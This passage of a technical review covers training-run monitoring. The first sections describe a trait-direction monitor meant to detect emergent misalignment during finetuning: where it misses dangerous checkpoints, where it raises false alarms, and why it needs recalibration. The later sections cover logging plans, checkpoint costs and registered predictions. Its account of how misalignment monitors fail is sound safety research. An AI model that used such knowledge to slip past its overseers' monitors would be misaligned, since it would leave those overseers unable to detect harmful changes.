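Drift along a direction also doesn't reliably show which behaviour is changing. Nghiem and colleagues tested each trait's behaviour separately at 593 calibration checkpoints, using 20 prompts per trait. On average, drift along a direction correlated no more strongly with the behaviour of the same name than with the other six behaviours (mean absolute correlation 0.27 in both cases). For harmlessness, the correlation was only 0.08. The researchers therefore treat the traits as coordinates for an overall alarm and don't claim to diagnose which trait is failing.

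The directions also seem to differ from those that cause the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues published six vectors that make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned when added to its activations. On average, 0.34% of a vector's squared length lay within the space spanned by the seven trait directions, which is within the range that random directions produce. The monitor therefore probably tracks a side effect of the mechanism, even though it is mechanism-derived.

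The wording of the prompts matters less. When GPT-4.1 rewrote all 70 system prompts, the AUROC barely changed, though the share of missed checkpoints rose from 2.2% to 4.5%. Random subsets of the original prompts gave an average false alarm rate of 6.6%, up from 2.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

### Benign finetuning also causes drift

Any finetuning changes a model, so a monitor has to distinguish harmful changes from ordinary ones. In the calibration runs, a single axis explained 78.6% of the variance in drift. It mainly combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking. For Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the models in almost the same direction, and only the distance differed.

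However, distance alone can be misleading. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. Their seven-number profiles differed. Nghiem and colleagues also compared matched benign and dangerous finetuning on a fourth dataset. The benign version also caused substantial drift, but changes across the seven numbers still distinguished it from the dangerous one.

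This control is valuable because the number-sequence runs barely moved along the main axis, so they were easy negatives. A signal that only detects change would not flag them, but it would wrongly flag a benign dataset that changes the model a lot. Howe's trap language served the same purpose for induction heads.

### Where the monitor needed recalibration

The team then changed the test conditions. The table shows the random forest's results at the 5% threshold, first with the existing calibration and then with a new one for the changed conditions.

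| Change | Existing calibration | New calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning in place of LoRA | 15% missed, 3% false alarms | not given |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% missed, no false alarms | 14% missed, no false alarms |
| Phi-4 14B | none missed, 16% false alarms | none missed, 6% false alarms |
| Mistral that was already misaligned at the start | 44% missed, no false alarms | none missed, 100% false alarms |

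Full finetuning updates all the weights, and the drift reached its full size within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis missed 31% of dangerous checkpoints, about twice as many as the full profile. Most of the profile's misses were on number sequences, where full finetuning did push some runs over the threshold. These checkpoints met the paper's definition of dangerous, so they should count as misses, although the paper argues that the monitor was right not to raise an alarm because the drift didn't indicate real damage to alignment. That argument fits the worst case, Mistral, where the model had become incoherent.

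The calibration from the smaller models failed completely on the larger Qwen model with the random forest, but missed only 16% with Ridge, the worst regressor in the main test. A flexible regressor can fit one set of models so closely that it fails on the next. The held-out datasets did not reveal this problem because they used the same four models.

The already misaligned Mistral model gave about 7% misaligned answers before the new finetuning. Recalibrating the monitor couldn't help at a 5% threshold, because it had learned to classify even the starting model as dangerous. The team therefore recommends testing the starting model's behaviour before relying on the alarm.

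Runs with five times as many examples needed a different monitor because drift accumulates over a long benign run. The team trained a classifier on the distance along the main axis, the step number and the ratio of the two, and added a benign run of 1,680 steps to the calibration data. This classifier caught every dangerous checkpoint in runs of 626 steps on risky financial advice. On Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, it gave no false alarms for Llama or Qwen, but it gave false alarms at 2.8% of checkpoints for Gemma and 20.7% for Mistral. A classifier of the same type that used the seven traits and the step number did much worse, with false alarms at 93% of Qwen's checkpoints. The seven traits had helped in short runs, but here the classifier overfitted to the calibration data.

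The benign example also had to be long enough. When the team replaced it with a 626-step run, the Llama monitor's false alarm rate on the longer benign runs was 28%, and the Mistral monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints. Developers therefore need benign runs at least as long as the run they want to monitor.

### Whether fixed directions keep their meaning

Monitoring a fixed set of directions is useful only if they still mean the same thing after training has changed the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors from early in pretraining still changed the finished assistant's behaviour as expected, although the directions kept shifting before they settled. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions for personality traits and found that their arrangement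 was highly stable between aligned models and finetuned versions with emergent misalignment. Both results support measuring drift along directions from the original model. Neither study tested an alarm for emergent misalignment, and a direction that can steer a model may still be a poor indicator of its behaviour.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited open models and found traits for which the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction, although a vector taken from a related finetuned model sometimes worked. It leaves open whether a map of such traits remains accurate after finetuning. A set of monitoring axes may therefore miss relevant traits because the original model refuses to display them when prompted.

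### Testing behaviour directly

The trait alarm rarely fires before the behavioural crossing, so its main benefit is that it takes less computation than the behavioural test. Nghiem and colleagues propose running the alarm at every checkpoint and the full test only when it fires. Calibrating the alarm takes much more work because it involves many finetuning runs with behavioural tests throughout. The saving therefore depends on how many later runs can reuse the calibration.

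For short runs, a developer could test the behaviour of every checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints every five steps in 40-step runs on insecure code, with models from four families. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, stopping early avoided misalignment completely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. This approach needs no access to activations and no calibration runs, and eight behavioural tests per run is a small amount of testing.

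Hallucination (made-up claims) may also give an earlier warning of misalignment than malicious answers do. *Emergent Misalignment*, presented at ICLR 2026, finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed medical and mathematical data and measured hallucination and malice at each checkpoint. In the medical runs, hallucination rose about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious traits appeared, a far longer lead than the trait monitor achieved. In the mathematical runs, hallucination rose but malice never followed, so an alarm based on hallucination would have been false.

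## Writing a logging plan before the run

If a developer decides what counts as an alarm only after reading the logs, nobody can tell how often that alarm would have been false. A short plan, dated before the run starts, avoids this. The plan should separate three sets of records:

- Alarm signals are a handful of numbers with thresholds. Only these may interrupt someone or change the run.
- The diagnostic record is a much wider set of statistics, without thresholds, that people read after an alarm or a failure.
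- Saved checkpoints and fixed probe inputs (texts or examples that stay the same throughout) let researchers later compute measures that nobody had thought of when training began.

| Decision | Alarm signals | Diagnostic record | Checkpoints and probe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Exact code, and whether a rise or a fall counts | Exact code | The probe inputs themselves, and whether to save the optimiser's state |
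| Layer | One named layer, or the maximum over a named group | Every layer separately | All layers |
| Cadence | Often enough to leave time to act | As often as the overhead allows | Dense early, then evenly spaced |
| Smoothing | Window length, using past readings only | None; keep raw values | None |
| Threshold | A number, or a rule for computing it from earlier runs | None | None |
| Event definition | A criterion that works during the run | None | Probe inputs that can test the criterion later |
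| Action on an alarm | One named response for each signal | Someone reads it | Save an extra checkpoint |

### Layer, cadence and action

Whether a signal reveals a problem can depend on which layers are logged. Schneider and colleagues compared two image networks whose gradients had similar distributions overall, although one network trained considerably worse. Separate histograms for each layer showed that many gradients in several of the worse network's layers were practically zero. The combined histogram had hidden this because the large layers near the output dominated it.

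A poor logging schedule can make a run useless for a later question. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) left out BLOOM, a family of open models, because its public checkpoints probably all came after the change under study. For its own small models, the team saved ten checkpoints at doubling token counts, from 500,000 to 256 million, and then 20 evenly spaced ones up to 10 billion. Schneider and colleagues also suggest frequent early readings. In one of their runs, the loss and gradient norm hardly moved for the first 100 steps, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian clearly fell.

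The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, an open-weight language model from the company Reflection. Loss and gradient spikes alerted the two engineers on call, who recorded each failure and restart in a shared logbook. Restarting wasted far more computing time than alerting someone, because training on 6,144 graphics processors (GPUs) typically took about an hour to get back to nearly full speed.

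### What logging costs

*Cockpit*, the 2021 debugging tool, shows roughly how much these statistics used to slow training. On an image classifier with about 900,000 weights, each statistic based only on gradients added at most about 25% to the running time. Most of those based on curvature added less than 100%, though the largest Hessian eigenvalue added much more. Schneider and colleagues could update the full set every 64 steps without a major slowdown. On ResNet-50, a larger image network, updates to even the least demanding set had to be limited to every fourth step to keep the running time from more than doubling.

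Memory was another limit because some of the statistics need a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Schneider and colleagues calculate that, with 128 examples, these gradients take up 437 MB for a 3.4 MB model. At the same batch size, a model with a billion weights would need about 512 GB. The tool reduces memory use by summarising each layer and then discarding its gradients.

In today's largest runs, collecting metrics from thousands of processors is a major source of overhead. Beam's team at first combined each metric across processors separately, which took about 15 seconds per step. Taking readings only every 100 steps cut the average to 150 milliseconds per step but lost most of the detail. The team then packed the metrics together, which cut the time to about one second per measured step and let them take readings every 10 steps, at an average of 100 milliseconds per step.

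*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another large open model, describes a similar problem. Training on 4,096 GPUs produced nearly 6 million monitoring messages per step, and waiting for them all would have doubled the step time. The team sent them to a separate server without waiting, which reduced the delay to about 100 milliseconds, probably a few per cent of a step.

More detailed records can also be practical in small runs. *Traceprop* (2026) stored a 2 KB compressed gradient from the last block of layers for every finetuning example, which slowed training by less than 1.1%. A million examples would take 2 GB. But nobody can record everything. *Flare* (2025) reports that a standard profiler, which times the operations in a run, wrote 5.5 GB per step for a 70-billion-weight model on 512 GPUs. Over 100,000 steps, that would be 550 TB, or about 45 TB compressed.

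### What checkpoints cost, and how records get lost

Saving a checkpoint adds little time to a run if training can continue during the save. In the small experiments of *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), startup, evaluations and checkpoint writes together added less than 1% to the running time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a save that blocked training and lengthened a step from about 735 seconds to 965. Beam's system wrote checkpoints in the background with negligible delay, even though each one was 7.7 TB.

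Storage is the harder limit. Beam's team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, and keeping 1,000 of them would take 7,700 TB. Developers can save space by keeping fewer checkpoints and storing only their weights. *K2-Horizon* comes with 68 checkpoints of its largest model, whose final weights take up 758 GB. If all 68 are that size, they total about 52 TB, more than twice the 21.6 TB of released training data. The 36 checkpoints of the smallest model would total about 80 GB.

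Saving only the weights rules out some later measurements, such as curvature adjusted for Adam, which also needs the optimiser's running averages. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves space by storing a layer again only once it has changed enough. This cut total storage by up to 22.6 times compared with another space-saving method. It suits crash recovery, but a later study might need the small changes it skips.

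The plan should also say where the logs go, who checks the copies and how long to keep them, because logs can be lost. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the hosting service no longer returned the log of one long run and the team couldn't find the local copy, so only 74 loss readings survive from after step 19,000. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, the team copied checkpoints off the rented machine throughout, but for most of the run the metrics for each step existed only on that machine.

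### A ledger of predictions

In a registered study, *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained language models with 11.5 million weights and tested whether they matched a pronoun to a name. After "Sue cried because", a model should prefer "she", although "he" is more common in the training text. In one run on web text, accuracy on such sentences reached 94% by step 925 but was close to zero by step 3,500. The loss curve did not show this change, and the model still did well on sentences about boys.

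The team committed its predictions, thresholds and scoring code to a public repository before reading the data for each test. Of the 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

| Group of predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Main set of runs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Theory of which rules survive | 0 | 2 | 0 |
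| Internal mechanism | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing the evidence for the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring the evidence | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A second rule ("a" or "an") | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A prediction became unscoreable if it failed a validity check the team had set in advance. For example, in one experiment the team edited the training text to weaken the pronoun rule. The rule disappeared as predicted, but the edit also damaged two unrelated skills in two of three seeds, so the team didn't count the result as a pass. Such checks can also hide failures, so a ledger should list the unscoreable predictions too.

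The failed predictions are among the most informative entries. Li and Sreedhar predicted that adding evidence for the rule back into the web text would restore the rule, but no dose did. The date on the prediction shows that this result surprised them. They also listed in advance seven results that would count against a whole group of claims, and two of these occurred.

Registering its measurement program in advance didn't protect the team from a fault in the program. The program counted the evidence for each rule, to test a theory of which rules survive. It could match only names that the tokeniser kept as single tokens, so it counted no events for girls' names in the web text. Running the code on a small sample first would probably have exposed the fault.

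The verdicts aren't fully consistent either. The registered classifier labels the three main web runs "unstable", meaning that accuracy was still changing at the end, but another table lists all three as cases where the rule was displaced. A plan should specify which label will be used to judge a claim.

Li and Sreedhar also trained 18 runs on three further seeds and have left them unevaluated for a replication. They registered two predictions about these runs and plan to score the predictions only once. The runs took about 8 of the project's 36 GPU-hours of training, or a little over a fifth. As with Howe's forecasts, readers have to rely on the team's own repository and its word that nobody has looked at the results.

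### Reserving runs to test discoveries

A team can explore freely and still test what it finds by dividing its runs into an open set and a reserved set. It looks for signals in the open set and tests them on the reserved one. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) keeps 80% of its runs open and reserves 20%, and it computes the cut-off for a good result from the open runs alone. When predicting failures, it counts only runs that are still active at the time of the forecast, so that failures that have already happened don't count as correct predictions.

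A reserved set of runs stops being a fresh test once analysts learn too much from it. For example, an analyst who sees that a signal scored 0.71 on the reserved runs can adjust it until it scores 0.80. A simple holdout therefore works only once. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, reveals less about the reserved runs. If a signal does about equally well on the open and reserved runs, the analyst sees only the open result. Otherwise, the analyst sees the reserved result with random noise added. This allows up to roughly n² tests with n reserved cases.

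Nakkiran and Błasiok (*The Generic Holdout*, 2018) go further and tell the analyst only whether the signal passed. If the analyst stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so an analyst who had assumed failure each time would have proposed the same candidates in the same order. The list therefore doesn't depend on the reserved data, and a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates is enough.

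Suppose an alarm passes if it never fires in *n* reserved negative runs. An alarm with a true false alarm rate of 20% passes with probability 0.8^n, which is 11% for 10 runs, 1.2% for 20 and 0.12% for 30. If the team must keep the chance of accepting any such alarm below 5%, it can't test even one candidate with 10 runs, but it can test four with 20 runs and 40 with 30 runs. The number of candidates it can test grows exponentially with the number of runs, as long as it stops after one or a few successes. The method works best if someone outside the team holds the runs and reports only "pass" or "fail".

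### Recording everything or registering first

Supporters of recording everything argue that nobody can register in advance a change they haven't imagined. *Step 3.5 Flash* gives an example from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many subnetworks and sends each token to only a few of them. In the deepest layers, the activations of one or two experts grew explosively while the loss hardly changed. The team could see this only because it recorded the size of each expert's output. It now recommends monitoring the ratio of the largest output to the median. *What Broke & Why* makes the same case with 22 findings from existing logs and checkpoints, without any new training.

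Supporters of registration reply that a discovery of this kind has no known error rate. The 22 findings may all be correct, but a reader can't calculate how many equally striking patterns would appear by chance in the same logs. To use the expert ratio as an alarm, a team would also need to know how often it widens in healthy runs. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, warn against presenting a hypothesis devised after seeing the results as if it had come first. In a survey they cite, 54% of psychologists admitted to doing this.

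Nakkiran and Błasiok note the criticism that registration slows research by preventing scientists from exploring the data before they choose a hypothesis. Bell and Kampman acknowledge a debate over whether registration suits computational work at all. They suggest registering the search procedure when researchers can't predict what the search will find.

The two positions are compatible if the team records widely, explores the data, and treats whatever it finds as a candidate to test in the next set of runs. The claim that storage is cheap is right for norms and other summaries, but wrong for complete checkpoints of very large models. Even an extensive record depends on choices made before the run. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) computed a new measure from gradients that another project, Pico-LM, had saved at 125 checkpoints. But Pico-LM had released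 gradients for only some layers, so the study couldn't assess the rest. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) makes such choices visible by listing the layers to record and the fixed evaluation text in its configuration.

### A one-page plan for a small model

This example is for a two-layer transformer with 10 million weights, trained on an artificial language for 12,000 steps. The event is the formation of induction heads, defined by the 2-nat criterion that Howe used. Nobody has tested this combination of alarms, so the thresholds are only starting values.

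| Alarm signal | Where to measure it | Direction | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | Highest-scoring head in layer 1 | Rise | Induction heads depend on it |
| Connection between heads' weights | Strongest pair across layers 1 and 2 | Rise | The two heads have to pass information |
| Gain on repeated tokens | Model output, 100 fixed texts | Rise | Early sign of the behaviour itself |
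| Prediction entropy | Model output, 100 other fixed texts | Fall | Did well in the comparison of 53 measures |
| Training loss | Average of the last 25 steps | Fall | Generic baseline that the others should beat |

The rest of the plan fits in a short list:

- Runs: ten ordinary seeds, three negative runs, and three more ordinary seeds that nobody evaluates until the end.
- Readings: every 25 steps from step 1,000. Convert each reading to the median-based z-score that the K2-Horizon team used for the loss, compared with the previous 40 readings.
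- False alarm budget: one per four runs across all five signals, so each signal may fire falsely in one run in 20. Alarms count from step 2,000, which leaves 400 checks. With independent Gaussian noise, the threshold is 3.66.
- Action: the first alarm from each signal saves a checkpoint and triggers a larger copying test. Training continues.
- Diagnostic record: gradient, weight and activation norms for every layer, and attention scores for every head, every 25 steps. None of these can raise an alarm.
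- Checkpoints: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, then every 250 steps from step 500. The 57 checkpoints take up about 2.3 GB per run without the optimiser's state. Copy them and the logs to a second location every day.
- Scoring: an alarm counts as a warning if it comes at least 250 steps before the event. An ordinary run with no event by step 12,000 is unscoreable for lead time. Publish every result.

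A signal that drifts steadily in one direction has a z-score of only about 1.4, so slow drift alone won't set off an alarm. But neighbouring readings are correlated, so the real false alarm rate may be well above the budget. The negative runs are there to check the rate.

Each negative run should rule out a different mistake. The first uses text without repetition, and the second is a blocked run in a language like Howe's trap. The third uses text with frequent but unreliable repetition, as in the text where Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads never formed.

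Three runs are enough to identify a bad alarm. A signal that gives false alarms in 5% of runs would do so in two or more of the three only 0.7% of the time, so the plan can include a rule to drop any signal that does. A single false alarm is weak evidence, because a signal at the 5% budget has a 14% chance of at least one in three runs. If all five signals were at the budget and independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across the three runs would be 54%.

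Three clean runs are too few to show that an alarm is good. Even if all three were of the same kind, they would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 63%. Each is of a different kind, and a single clean run is compatible with a rate of up to 95% for its kind. Three runs are also too few to set a threshold reliably. If the team raised the threshold to just above the highest reading in three similar runs, a fourth would still exceed it 25% of the time on average, because each of the four is equally likely to have the highest peak. Lowering that average to 5% takes 19 runs.

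The model is small enough that the team could do many more negative runs. Li and Sreedhar's runs took about 0.43 GPU-hours each. At that rate, the 59 clean runs needed to show a false alarm rate below 5% would take about 25 GPU-hours for each kind of negative run.
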